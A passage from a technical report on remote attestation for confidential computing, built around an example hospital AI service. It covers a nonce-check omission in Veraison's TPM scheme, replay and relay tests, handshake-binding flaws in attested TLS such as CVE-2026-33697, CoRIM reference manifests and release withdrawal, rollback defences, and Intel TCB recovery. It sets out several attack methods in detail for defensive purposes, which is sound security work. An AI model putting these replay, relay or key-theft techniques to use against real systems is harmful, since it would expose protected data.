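| psa-iot | Arm's security architecture for small devices | Yes |
| arm-cca | Arm's confidential virtual machines | Yes |
| sevsnp | AMD SEV-SNP | Yes |
| tpm-enacttrust | TPM | No |
| parsec-tpm | TPM | No |

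A successful replay test on AMD hardware would therefore have shown nothing about how the same Veraison installation handled TPM quotes.

### The fix and its limits

Sokolov's fix adds one line to the scheme to copy ExtraData into the claims that Veraison passes to its policy engine. It also adds a short policy that compares this value with the session's nonce and sets the overall status to contraindicated if they differ.

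The two nonces are in different text encodings. One uses the characters + and / where the other uses - and _, so the policy converts one encoding before comparing them. Without the conversion, the policy would reject any valid quote whose encoded nonce contains one of those characters, as roughly three in four random 32-byte nonces do.

Sokolov then submitted the same quote, byte for byte, to the patched verifier twice. The verifier rated it affirming in its own session and contraindicated in a new session with a different nonce. However, the policy changes only the overall status. The replayed quote's more detailed score for the software keeps its old value, so a relying party that reads the score and ignores the status would still trust the machine.

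Installation can also go wrong because Veraison compiles each scheme into its server images, and Sokolov found that an ordinary rebuild may reuse the old compiled version. If an operator added only the new line, the nonce would be available but nothing would compare it. The policy alone would probably reject every quote, since it would find no nonce in the evidence.

Sokolov reported the problem to the project on 28 June 2026. A contributor proposed a change on 10 July, and a maintainer had approved it by the time of the paper. The change makes the nonce available to policies and adds tests for replay, but it does not include Sokolov's policy. Anyone who runs Veraison with TPM evidence should therefore check that an active policy makes the comparison, whatever their version.

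The study has one author and used an emulated TPM, which provides no hardware protection. The emulation hardly weakens the finding, because the scheme would skip the same comparison for a quote from a real chip. The evidence for parsec-tpm is weaker, because Sokolov read its source but did not run it. For tpm-enacttrust, he released results for the three baseline cases and the two patched runs, but lists no result file for a replay against the unpatched version. The evidence for that part of the claim is therefore mainly the source code, which is fairly conclusive because a scheme cannot reject a quote over a field it never reads. Upstream developers also treated the omission as worth fixing.

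### A replay test for any verifier

Sokolov's cases suggest a test that an operator can run in an afternoon. The operator needs a healthy attester, a way to save evidence as raw bytes, and permission to open sessions with the verifier. Reference values, keys and policy should stay the same so that a change in them can't explain a rejection.

| Submission | Required verdict | Meaning of a different verdict |
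|---|---|---|
| New evidence in its own session, before the nonce expires | Accept | The set-up is faulty, and the rejections below prove nothing |
| The same bytes in a second session with a new nonce | Reject because the nonce does not match | The verifier does not compare the nonce |
| New, unused evidence in its own session, just after the nonce expires | Reject because the nonce has expired | The verifier does not enforce its time limit |
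| New evidence in its own session, with one byte of the signed data changed | Reject because the signature is invalid | The verifier does not check the signature, or the tester changed a byte outside the signed data |

The tester should check the reason for each rejection as well as the verdict. For instance, if the tester reuses the first quote for the expiry test, the verifier may reject it because its nonce has already been used, and the result would not show whether the verifier checks expiry. The tester should end by repeating the first submission with new evidence. Otherwise, a verifier that crashed partway through and began rejecting everything would appear to pass.

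Unpatched Veraison passes the first and fourth tests for TPM quotes and fails the second. An attacker might also combine the second and fourth by overwriting an old quote's nonce with the new session's. The verifier must reject this quote too. A verifier that accepts it either does not check the signature or reads the nonce from outside the signed data.

Past flaws suggest other cases:

- Submit evidence with an empty or missing nonce field. According to Sardar and colleagues, Cocos AI, a system for confidential AI workloads, published an advisory in August 2026 because its software could accept SEV-SNP evidence with empty or omitted report data.
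- Open several sessions and compare the nonces. Vulners' *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks* describes attestation software that used a fixed value, so replayed evidence would have matched every time.
- Submit evidence twice in the same session. The second attempt must fail.
- For the example service, pair a new TDX quote with an old GPU report, then an old quote with a new report. Both pairs must fail.

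Because the Veraison schemes differed, the operator should run the test for each type of evidence the verifier accepts, and again after each upgrade or policy change. The tester should also check that the relying party acts on a rejection. A key service that reads the wrong field, for example, could release the decryption key even though the verifier correctly rejected the evidence.

### Fresh evidence from the wrong machine

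A verifier can pass all these tests and still fail to stop a relay attack, in which the hospital sends its records to an attacker. Suppose the attacker runs an ordinary, unprotected server and gets the hospital to connect to it. When the hospital sends a nonce, the attacker opens a connection to the genuine example service, forwards the nonce, and passes the new quote back to the hospital. The quote has the right nonce and measurements and is less than a second old, but it describes a different machine from the one the hospital is connected to.

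WhatsApp's service for processing messages with AI in protected machines shows that a fix for replay may not prevent relay. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the service originally lacked a freshness check. An attacker who compromised one session could have presented its attestation report indefinitely from a fake server anywhere. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed this by including in each report the random number that the client sends when it opens a connection, so an old report fails. But an attacker in the middle can still copy the client's random number into its own connection to the genuine service and obtain a matching report.

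Preventing relay requires tying the evidence to the encrypted connection. Most such connections use TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. In a TLS 1.3 handshake, the client and server each send half of a key exchange, from which both compute a shared secret. The server then sends its certificate and a signature that proves it holds the matching private key. After the handshake, they encrypt application data, such as patient records, with keys derived from the shared secret and the handshake messages.

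Attested TLS adds evidence to this exchange, at one of three points:

- Before the handshake, the server creates evidence and places it in its certificate. Intel's RA-TLS works this way.
- During the handshake, the server creates evidence in response to the client's opening message.
- After the handshake, the client requests evidence over the encrypted connection.

### Seven ways to bind evidence during the handshake

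In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined seven values that a server could put in its evidence during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The property they tested was that if a client accepts evidence on a connection with secret x, and the genuine server made that evidence on a connection with secret y, then x must equal y.

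The tests covered three levels, each for a different secret. Level 1 is the shared secret from the key exchange, level 2 is the key that protects the client's handshake messages, and level 3 is the key that protects application data. Each level implies the ones below it. The hospital needs level 3 for its records because that key protects them in transit.

| Value in the evidence | Known users | Highest level reached |
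|---|---|---|
| 1. The client's TLS random number | Meta, before it updated its specification | None |
| 2. A separate attestation nonce | None named | None |
| 3. The early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | None named | 1 |
| 4. The server's public key | None named | None |
| 5. Attestation nonce and early exporter | None named | 1 |
| 6. Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification | None |
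| 7. Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An early version of a proposed IETF standard | 1 |

The users come from slides and a later draft, both by Sardar and colleagues. According to an earlier version of that draft, published through the IETF, the early exporter reaches level 1, a new method that the researchers propose reaches level 2, and level 3 may be impossible during the handshake. They attribute the problem to the client binding evidence to a server that has not yet proved its identity.

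Methods 1 and 2 fail against an attacker who merely forwards a number. Methods that include the server's public key are harder to defeat, because the attacker also needs the server's private TLS key to sign as the server. The researchers assume that this key may have leaked.

NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry for the Cocos AI flaw in the US government's vulnerability database, lists physical access to the server, side channels and attacks on the processor's speculative execution as ways the private key could leak. Sardar and colleagues add that the machine may have generated a weak key. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while reporting success, and a virtual machine restored from a copy might repeat its earlier random numbers. A valid quote shows which public key the software supplied, but not that the private key is unpredictable or that nobody else has it.

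An attacker who can extract a key from a protected machine might also be able to read the patient records through the same weakness. But stealing a key once is easier than reading memory continuously, and the key lets the attacker impersonate the service from another machine for as long as the genuine service keeps the same key and answers requests for evidence. Using a different key for each connection would shorten that period.

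*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes two ways an attacker can obtain a client's secret while the genuine service still does the work. The attacker can copy the state that lets the genuine service receive secrets, or use a live protected environment that the client's policy accepts. If the policy is loose enough, the second method requires no stolen key. For example, a hospital that accepts any TDX machine with current firmware, without checking the software and the service's identity, would also accept an attacker's TDX machine.

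### How serious it is, and how vendors replied

CVE-2026-33697 affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. According to NVD, a redesign in version 0.7.0 did not fix the flaw, and no patch existed when the entry appeared on 26 March 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and classes the attack as local and highly complex.

Sardar and colleagues compare this score with the lower scores of several attacks on confidential-computing hardware and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. The comparison is shaky because the Cocos AI attack needs a stolen key, and some of those hardware attacks could be used to steal one. Their list of 14 published entries also needs care, because three describe the same Cocos AI flaw in different catalogues and another concerns policies that fail to detect substituted container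 images. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the fault lies in one way of binding evidence to a connection and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. He works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but the NVD description supports him on this point.

The vendors mostly accepted the finding. In Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, the company published a technical response to the findings. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, later announced a redesign for Cocos AI that they say reaches level 2. The timeline in the draft by Sardar and colleagues records the other replies:

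- The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable prototype on 22 July 2026.
- Edgeless Systems published an advisory on 29 July acknowledging that Contrast's attestation was susceptible to relay attacks.
- Privasys, another vendor, published advisories on 3 September and moved to attestation after the handshake the next day.

The draft, from September 2026, classes Contrast and Meta's service as still vulnerable. Its timeline includes no acknowledgement from Meta.

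The IETF has a working group for this problem, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT). According to Sardar (2026), the official who oversees the group asked for an exhaustive study of attestation during the handshake. One vulnerable proposal was withdrawn on 23 July. Its successor, which Sardar and colleagues also consider vulnerable, keeps evidence in the handshake and adds a way to attest again later. A competing proposal uses attestation only after the handshake. Sardar co-wrote it, so he has a stake in the outcome, although the group has published its ProVerif models for others to check.

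Sending evidence during the handshake lets the client learn whether it has reached a protected machine before it sends any data. Sardar and colleagues reply that long connections need repeated attestation, so a system will have to support attestation after the handshake anyway, and supporting it during the handshake as well only adds complexity. Their argument is strong for a service that stays connected for hours. If attestation happens after the handshake, a client that makes one short request loses a round trip, but it can still hold back its data until the evidence arrives.

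### Binding the example service's connections

After the handshake, both ends of a TLS connection can derive an extra value, known as exported keying material, from the connection's secrets. The hospital sends a nonce over the finished connection, and the virtual machine requests a quote with

report data = SHA-512( nonce ‖ exported value ‖ SHA-384(GPU report) )

The hospital derives the exported value itself and gives it to the verifier as the expected value. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different secrets, so the genuine service's quote contains a value that does not match the hospital's. Stealing the TLS key does not help, because the attacker cannot make the two connections share their secrets.

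This requires a new quote for each connection, which the hospital's passport arrangement was meant to avoid. If the hospital keeps that arrangement, the result it receives should at least contain the public key from the evidence, and the hospital should check that the server it has reached uses that key. The hospital is still exposed if the private key leaks.

The key service can also reduce its risk by encrypting the model's decryption key to a public key from inside the virtual machine. The startup program generates the key pair there and puts the public key's digest in the report data. An attacker who relays the exchange receives only ciphertext. This too depends on keeping the private key secret, but the program can use a new pair at each start and delete it after use.

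The operator can add a relay test to the replay tests. The tester runs a program that accepts the hospital's test connection, opens another to the genuine service, and forwards the nonce and the quote between them. The system passes if the hospital's software refuses to send data. The tester should then repeat the test after giving the program a copy of the server's TLS key from a test machine. A system that binds evidence only to the public key will pass the first run and fail the second.

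Binding evidence to a connection still does not establish who owns the machine. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes diversion attacks, in which an attacker who has the attestation key of any machine in the world redirects a connection to that machine. The attacker can then sign any quote, including one with the right exported value. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, reports diversion attacks against both RA-TLS and the since-withdrawn proposal.

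To resist diversion, the verifier must be able to identify the machines that the hospital's provider owns. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines, and argues that this also counters relay attacks if physical attacks are infeasible on the organisation's premises. That protection is incomplete because some of the ways NVD lists to extract a TLS key may not require physical access. A list of approved machines also fails if the thief's attestation key came from one of them.

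## Versioning reference values and appraisal policies

Even a fresh quote from the right machine can describe software that nobody should still be running. The verifier will detect this only if its reference values and policy are up to date.

### What a reference manifest contains

Publishers distribute reference values in signed files called manifests. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a format for them, CoRIM. Version 12 of the draft, from November 2026, is in the IETF working group's last call for comments.

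A CoRIM manifest has an identifier and one or more tags. Each tag is a block of statements about a piece of hardware, firmware or software, such as the digest a verifier should expect. The manifest may also name a profile, a document that explains how to read the tags for one kind of device. A verifier that doesn't recognise the profile must reject the whole manifest.

A signed manifest must carry its creator's signature, and other parties can add theirs. A verifier's policy may require several signatures. In the example service, the policy could block a new model release until both the developer and an outside safety reviewer have signed its manifest.

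CoRIM offers several ways to date, correct or retire reference values, and they are easy to confuse:

| Mechanism | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tag version | A higher number marks a corrected tag for the same software release | It does not mark a new release |
| "Replaces" link | Verifiers must disregard the older tag | The draft defines it for correcting errors, not for retiring a release |
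| Validity period | The signer promises to maintain information about the manifest's status until a given date | It is optional for a manifest |
| Revocation | Verifiers must discard a manifest that an authorised source has revoked | The verifier has to hear about it |
| Tag list | Verifiers use only the tags that a current list activates | It works only if the verifier's policy requires such lists |

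Tag lists suit a model service best, because a publisher can withdraw a release without changing its manifest. A list also takes effect all at once, and the verifier rejects the entire list if it lacks any of the tags, so it can't end up with the new weights digest but not the new virtual machine image.

However, in the draft by Birkholz and colleagues, the verifier activates the tags on every currently valid list. If a new list omits release 7 but last week's list includes it, release 7 stays active until the old list expires, unless the verifier's policy is to discard older lists. The draft permits such a policy, and anyone who runs a verifier with tag lists should set one.

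### A match shows only that the version is known

For GPUs, the verifier gets its manifests from NVIDIA's Reference Integrity Manifest service. NVIDIA says it generates each manifest when it builds a driver or VBIOS, and signs the manifest. The manifests cover the card's hardware configuration, its firmware, its state during and after startup, and the small programs that the driver loads onto the card.

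An IETF wiki page describes how the service worked in April 2025. NVIDIA names each entry by product and version, so `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05` is the manifest for driver 535.104.05 on the chip in the H100.

The verifier requests the manifest for whichever driver the GPU's evidence names, so the machine's operator chooses the manifest by choosing the driver. If the operator installs a two-year-old driver with a known flaw, the verifier fetches that driver's manifest, checks its signature and finds that every record matches. NVIDIA has no reason to change the manifest, since it correctly describes the old driver and people may need it to investigate old evidence. The match shows that the card is running a genuine NVIDIA driver, but to reject the old one, the policy needs a separate rule, such as a minimum driver version based on NVIDIA's security notices.

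Expiry dates may not help either. The manifest decoded on the wiki page, for one of NVIDIA's network cards, has no validity period. The certificate for its signing key is valid from the start of 2025 to the end of 2039. NVIDIA could revoke the certificate, but that would affect every manifest signed with the same key. The service also sends a "last_updated" time, but it is outside the signed manifest, so anyone who can alter the response can alter the time. The response also doesn't specify how long clients should keep a copy, so each verifier must choose its own interval. NVIDIA may have changed some of this since 2025.

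The file format has versions too. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, its networking manifests follow version 06 of the CoRIM draft. Version 07 removed two outer markers, and the wiki page describes stripping them by hand before using the file. A routine verifier upgrade could therefore make an unchanged manifest unreadable, and uncompromised machines would then fail attestation.

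### Replacing release 7 with release 8

Suppose the developer of the example service plans to replace release 7 in June:

| Date | Step | Releases accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The developer builds release 8, encrypts the weights and hashes the encrypted file | 7 |
| 2 June | The developer publishes a signed manifest for release 8 and a list that activates both releases; a test machine passes | 7 and 8 |
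| 3 June | The key service starts to release the key for release 8, and the operator starts the first machines | 7 and 8 |
| 4–9 June | The operator moves traffic in stages | 7 and 8 |
| 10 June | The key service stops releasing the key for release 7 | 7 and 8 |
| 12 June | The operator stops the last release 7 machine, and the developer publishes a list without release 7 | 8 |

The developer hashes the encrypted file because the key service checks the machine before releasing the key, when the startup program has only the encrypted weights to hash. If the developer published a digest of the decrypted weights instead, no machine's measurement would match it. Each release also needs its own key, because with a shared key, a machine that passed the check for release 8 could also decrypt release 7.

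The key service stops supporting release 7 two days before the verifier does. New release 7 machines then can't start, but those already running continue to pass the hospital's checks until they finish their work. If the developer removed release 7 from the list first, the hospital would refuse machines that were still handling its traffic.

Release 8 may also need a new virtual machine image. If the policy lists acceptable images and weights separately, two images and two sets of weights allow four combinations, although the developer has tested only two. Adding a choice of two GPU drivers makes eight. The policy should instead list each tested combination as a single entry.

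Publishing the digest late causes an outage. If the verifier gets it on 4 June, every release 8 machine fails appraisal on 3 June and the key service withholds the key. Release 7 machines can handle the work in the meantime, which is one benefit of the overlap. The greater danger is that an engineer under pressure copies the measurement from a rejected machine into the accepted list. That machine will then pass even if someone has tampered with it, because the verifier is comparing its measurement with a copy of the same measurement. The reference value therefore has to come from the developer's build.

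An overlap that never ends is easy to forget because it causes no outage. After ten releases, the verifier accepts all ten, and a dishonest operator can run whichever has the most useful flaw. The safest approach is to write the end date for release 7 into the policy on 2 June, so that anyone who needs more time has to ask for it.

### Withdrawing release 7 at once

Suppose instead that on 5 June, with half the traffic moved, the developer discovers that release 7 sometimes misstates drug doses for children. The developer now withdraws the release first and deals with the lost capacity afterwards:

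1. The key service stops releasing the key for release 7.
2. The developer publishes a list without release 7 and sends it to the verifier immediately.
3. The operator stops all release 7 machines and starts more with release 8.
4. The hospital discards stored results for release 7 and closes its connections to those machines.

The first two steps don't affect a machine that is already running, because it has the decrypted weights in memory. Suppose the verifier downloads the list on its usual hourly schedule, results last five minutes, and the hospital keeps connections open for up to eight hours. The hospital could still be sending records to release 7 nine hours and five minutes after the withdrawal. Sending the list immediately would save only the first hour. Most of the delay comes from the open connections, so the developer needs a way to alert the hospital directly.

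On 5 June, release 8 can take over. If the flaw had appeared in May, the developer might have wanted to go back to release 6. A verifier that rejects lower version numbers to stop attackers would also block this rollback. The developer would have to confirm that release 6 lacks the flaw and publish it again under a new, higher number.

The verifier should also distinguish a withdrawn release from an unknown one. If the verifier's owner deletes the withdrawn digest, a machine running release 7 fails with the same message as a machine with altered weights. An engineer might then restore the digest, assuming somebody forgot to publish it. CoRIM reference values can describe undesired states as well as desired ones, so the owner can keep the digest on a list of forbidden values with the reason for its withdrawal. The verifier should reject a forbidden value even if a manifest accepts it.

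The hospital then has to find the summaries that release 7 has already written. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that, for each grant application, the protected machine would sign a timestamped record linking the application's hash, the measurement of the model and scoring rubric, and the output. One purpose is to detect when an agency has used the wrong model version, by mistake or deliberately. With similar records, the hospital could retrieve every summary from release 7 and have a doctor check the doses.

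### Stopping an old list from coming back

An attacker who wants release 7 to pass on 6 June can use the list from 2 June, which accepts that release and has a valid signature. In a rollback attack, the attacker replaces the newer list with the older one, perhaps through a compromised download mirror. In a freeze attack, the attacker blocks the newer list so that the verifier keeps using the one it has. Restoring a verifier from an old backup can accidentally have the same effect as a rollback.

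Numbering the lists stops a simple rollback. The verifier stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any list with a lower one. If the list of 2 June is number 11 and the emergency list is number 12, a verifier that has accepted the emergency list will reject the 2 June list. A new or restored server has no record of that highest number, so its configuration should include a recent starting number.

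An expiry date lets the verifier detect a freeze, in which an attacker withholds newer lists. Version numbers can't do this because the verifier never sees the higher number. If the developer signs a list every six hours and makes each valid for 24 hours, an attacker can keep the verifier on an old list for at most a day, and the developer can miss three signings in a row without causing an outage. A shorter validity period would limit the attacker further but leave less time to repair the signing system. CoRIM requires a validity period for tag lists but doesn't specify its length.

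A transparency log protects against misuse of the signing key. It is a public record that its operator should only be able to add to. The log's server hashes all the entries into a tree and signs the top value, so anyone can check that a later tree still contains everything in an earlier one. A verifier can require proof that a list is in the log, which takes about 20 hashes for a million entries. If a thief signs a false list with the developer's key, such a verifier will reject it unless it is in the log, where the developer can see it.

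| Attack | List numbers | Expiry dates | Transparency log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve list 11 to a verifier that has list 12 | Stop it | Stop it once list 11 expires | Does not stop it, because list 11 is still in the log |
| Block list 12 | No effect | Stop it once list 11 expires | Reveals list 12 if the verifier can reach the log and looks for newer entries |
| Sign a false list with a stolen key | No effect | No effect | Exposes it if the developer monitors the log |

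Withdrawal therefore depends mainly on version numbers and expiry dates. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices on Apple's servers, adds a log of software releases. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders list the releases, check the log's consistency, download the binaries for each release and run them in a virtual machine. According to what appears to be Apple's description of the log, reproduced in a ComputerBase forum post, Apple publishes each image within 90 days of logging it, or earlier if relevant updates are available, and nobody can remove an entry without detection.

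If that text is accurate, a device may use a release for up to 90 days before outsiders can inspect it. The log is permanent, which helps investigators, but a flawed release also stays in it after Apple has fixed the flaw. Devices therefore need other, current information to know which logged releases they may still use.

### Recording why a verdict changed

A policy is software, and a small edit can change the verdict on thousands of machines. Suppose a quote passes on 4 June, and the verifier rejects the same quote when it judges it again on 6 June. The verifier's owner can explain the difference if each result records what went into it:

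| Recorded item | 4 June | 6 June |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the evidence | a41f… | a41f… |
| Policy name, version and digest | hospital, 14, 07c2… | hospital, 14, 07c2… |
| Release list | 11 | 12 |
| GPU driver manifest | 535.104.05, 9be0… | 535.104.05, 9be0… |
| Verifier build | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

Only the release list differs, and comparing lists 11 and 12 shows that the developer withdrew release 7. If the verifier build had also changed, the owner would have to run the stored evidence through the old build with the new list and the new build with the old list. That requires keeping old builds, policies and manifests.

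The policy's digest matters as well as its name. In Trustee, a request specifies the policy by an identifier. If someone edits the policy file without changing the identifier, the records will show the same identifier for two different sets of rules. CoRIM requires a new identifier for any change to a profile, however small, and the same rule would work well for policies.

The verifier also has to use one fixed set of inputs for each verdict. Birkholz and colleagues describe a procedure in which it collects all its inputs first and accepts no more until it has finished. Without this rule, list 12 could arrive partway through, and no one could trace the result to a single list number.

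Stored evidence lets the owner test a policy before using it. The owner can run yesterday's evidence through version 15 and see which machines' verdicts would change. The test should also include evidence that must fail, such as a quote from release 7 after that release has been withdrawn. A mistake that makes the policy accept everything is harder to notice than one that rejects valid machines, because no honest operator will complain.

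An attacker who restores an old policy gains as much as one who restores an old list, so policies need signatures and rising version numbers too. The hospital can also refuse results from any policy below version 14, but only if it knows what each version requires. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's confidential AI service on Azure publishes its attestation policy, including the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

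### Measuring the verification code

The "verifier build" in the record covers a lot of code, because verifiers usually need a separate module for each type of evidence, as Veraison does. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trustee has 11 such modules. They run directly inside the verifier, so an attacker who exploits a bug in one can compromise the verifier's verdicts on every platform.

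TrustMee moves this code out of the verifier. The machine sends its evidence together with the program that checks it, or a reference to that program. A dishonest machine could send a program that approves anything, so the verifier treats the program as one more thing to measure:

1. It hashes the program and checks its signature, if it has one.
2. It runs the program in a sandbox that limits its computing time and access to the network.
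3. It adds the program's hash and the signer's public key to the claims that the program extracts from the evidence.
4. It checks all of these against the policy and signs the result.

A program that approves everything will still run, but the policy will not list its hash or signer. The verifier must choose the policy without relying on the program's output. Otherwise, a fake program could output a false record of checking a TDX quote, and the verifier would apply the TDX rules.

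With this design, every result identifies the exact code that interpreted the evidence. If someone discovers that a program skips the nonce check, the policy's owner can remove that program's hash and find every result that depended on the program.

The checking program then needs its own release process. If the policy lists exact hashes, an attacker can't substitute an older program, but the owner must update the policy after every fix. If the policy accepts any program from a trusted signer, fixes work immediately, but every old program with that signature also remains valid. This is a serious weakness because the machine being checked chooses which program to send. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues put an expiry date on each signature and recommend checking for revocation as well. Their verifier caches compiled programs, so an operator should make sure that it repeats these checks on cached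 copies.

The researchers report that TrustMee adds less than 3 milliseconds to verifying AMD SEV-SNP evidence, and doesn't slow TDX verification once the verifier has the program in its cache. A larger limitation is that TrustMee can't detect faulty logic in an approved program. The researchers also assume that nobody has compromised the host software that does the measuring. The CoRIM draft suggests running the verifier inside a TEE that can itself be attested, which would give the hospital some evidence about that software too.

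### Exact digests or general rules

The choice between exact hashes and trusted signers applies to everything a verifier measures. A policy can also set a minimum version or require certain properties:

| Rule | To accept a new release | To withdraw an old one | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact digest | Add its digest | Remove its digest | A late update causes an outage |
| Trusted signer | Do nothing | Let the signature expire or revoke it | Every old signed version passes |
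| Trusted signer and minimum security version | Do nothing | Raise the minimum | The publisher must number releases correctly |
| Required properties | Do nothing if it has them | Require a property it lacks | The policy may omit an important property |

The minimum should apply to a security version, which the developer raises when fixing a flaw, rather than to the release number. Suppose releases 7.0 and 8.0 share a flaw that the developer fixes in 7.1 and 8.1. No minimum release number accepts 7.1 while rejecting 8.0. If 7.0 and 8.0 have security version 1, and 7.1 and 8.1 have security version 2, a minimum security version of 2 accepts only the fixed releases.

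The evidence for a weights file has no field for a security version. CoRIM lets the developer supply one through a conditional endorsement, under which the verifier adds a given claim if it finds a given digest. The manifest for 7.0 can then stay available with a valid signature, because it gives that release security version 1 and the policy rejects anything below 2. An attacker would have to roll back the policy to get the old release accepted. AMD SEV-SNP handles virtual machine images more directly, since the image's owner signs a security version that later appears in the attestation report.

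Checking a version number against a single minimum can fail when the number represents several components. AMD combines the patch levels of several firmware components into a 64-bit number, with one byte for each. Suppose there are only two components, with minimums of 3 and 8. The combined minimum is 3 × 256 + 8 = 776. A machine with levels 4 and 0 has the number 4 × 256 + 0 = 1,024 and passes, although its second component is eight levels too low. Glaze (2024) warns of such downgrade attacks in *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report*. But the draft, which has expired, still uses CoRIM's ordinary numerical comparison, which would accept this machine, so a policy should compare each component separately.

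Rules about properties are useful when configurations change often. In the example service, the container policy's digest changes whenever the operator changes a permitted container. TrustMee includes a program that checks that the policy's digest matches the one in the hardware evidence, then reads the policy. The program reports which containers and commands the policy permits, along with its debugging settings. The verifier can then require that debugging is off and that every container is on an approved list, without needing a new reference value for each deployment. The program still compares the fixed part of the policy, which contains the enforcement rules, with approved digests, because a list of permitted containers is of little use unless the rules enforce it.

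For the example service, exact digests make sense for the weights, since the developer rarely releases them and any unexpected change is a reason to stop. Minimum security versions suit the processor firmware and GPU driver, which have many acceptable builds. Property rules suit the container policy if the verifier can read it.

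## Checking firmware against published security fixes

A minimum security version protects the hospital only if someone raises it after a flaw becomes public. Intel publishes signed lists that give the status of each combination of firmware versions, and a verifier can download them. AMD publishes bulletins, which the verifier's owner has to turn into minimum versions.

### How unchanged evidence becomes out of date

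Intel assigns a security version number to each part of the trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware, firmware and software that TDX's protection depends on. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post by the moderator Scott_R_Intel on Intel's support forum, defines a TCB level as the set of these numbers for one platform. For each processor, Intel issues certificates that record sixteen component versions, each from 0 to 255, and a version number with a larger range for the enclave that certifies the signing key. The TDX quote adds the version of the TDX module.

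The verifier downloads Intel's list of levels for that processor model and reads it from the newest level down. It stops at the first level where each of the machine's numbers is at least as high as the listed one, and assigns that level's status to the machine.

Suppose there were only two components, and Intel fixed a flaw in the TDX module on 10 February:

| Date of the list | Microcode | TDX module | Status |
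|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | 9 | 5 | UpToDate |
| 11 February | 9 | 6 | UpToDate |
| 11 February | 9 | 5 | OutOfDate |

Microcode is the updatable low-level code inside the processor. A machine with microcode 9 and TDX module 5 matches the only level in the first list. In the second list, it does not meet the top level but matches the one below. The verifier could get both results from the same stored quote.

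Intel calls this process TCB recovery and numbers each event. It tries to hold two a year, according to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, and most security fixes to TCB components lead to a higher required level. If a recovery doesn't affect a processor, Intel recertifies the existing level with a newer date.

Intel's documentation for Trust Authority lists six possible statuses:

| Status | Firmware and platform software | What else the machine needs |
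|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | Current | Nothing known |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Current | Changes to the software in the virtual machine |
| ConfigurationNeeded | Current | Changes to the hardware configuration |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Current | Both |
| OutOfDate | Lacks fixes from the latest recovery | The missing updates |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | Lacks fixes from the latest recovery | The missing updates and a configuration change |

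A policy that accepts only UpToDate may reject a machine whose owner has already made the software changes, because the processor cannot detect them. If the developer identifies which images contain the changes, a verifier can check for those images using the virtual machine's measurements, and the policy can accept SWHardeningNeeded for them alone.

### "Early", "standard" and numbered recoveries

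Intel signs more than one current list. A verifier that requests collateral with the parameter update=early gets the newest recovery. With update=standard, the default in Intel's service, it gets the newest recovery that is at least 12 months old.

The dates come from Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*:

| Recovery | Available as "early" | Becomes "standard" |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
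| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21, for TDX only | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

With two recoveries a year, one often falls between those that the two settings return. From 10 February to 12 May 2026, for instance, "early" returned recovery 21 and "standard" returned 18. An operator who had just installed the fixes for recovery 20 could not check that work with either setting. Intel therefore added the parameter tcbEvaluationDataNumber, which lets the verifier choose a specific recovery. Another call, tcbevaluationdatanumbers, returns the recent numbers.

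All these lists have valid Intel signatures. If the verifier's owner has chosen "early" but the cache that supplies the collateral downloads "standard" lists, the signature and expiry checks will still pass. This is a risk when the operator of the machine also runs the cache. The verifier should read the recovery number inside the signed list and reject the list if the number is too low.

### What a machine gets on 4 December 2026

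Suppose the example service runs on a fourth-generation Xeon server. Recovery 20 requires version 1.5.16 of the TDX module on that processor, and recovery 21 requires 1.5.24. The operator has installed everything recovery 20 requires but none of the February 2026 fixes. A second server has those fixes too.

| Setting on 4 December 2026 | Recovery applied | Server with module 1.5.16 | Server with module 1.5.24 |
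|---|---|---|---|
| "Standard", or no setting | 20 | UpToDate | UpToDate |
| Number 20 | 20 | UpToDate | UpToDate |
| Number 21 | 21 | OutOfDate | UpToDate |
| "Early", if 21 is the newest | 21 | OutOfDate | UpToDate |

By then, Intel's fixes will have been public for 297 days. Under the default, the first server will count as up to date for another 68 days.

The missing fixes matter for this service. Intel (2026) rates the February advisory as high severity. One of the flaws it covers is a race condition that may let an attacker who controls the host's system software gain privileges, and the operator of a rented server has that control.

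In December, "early" returns recovery 21 unless Intel has begun recovery 22. Intel's June 2026 list ends at 21. On 11 August, in an advisory about some Xeon 6 processors, Intel (2026) wrote that a recovery "is planned" but gave no number or date, so recovery 22 may not exist yet. A verifier's owner should check by calling tcbevaluationdatanumbers before writing 21 into a policy as the newest number.

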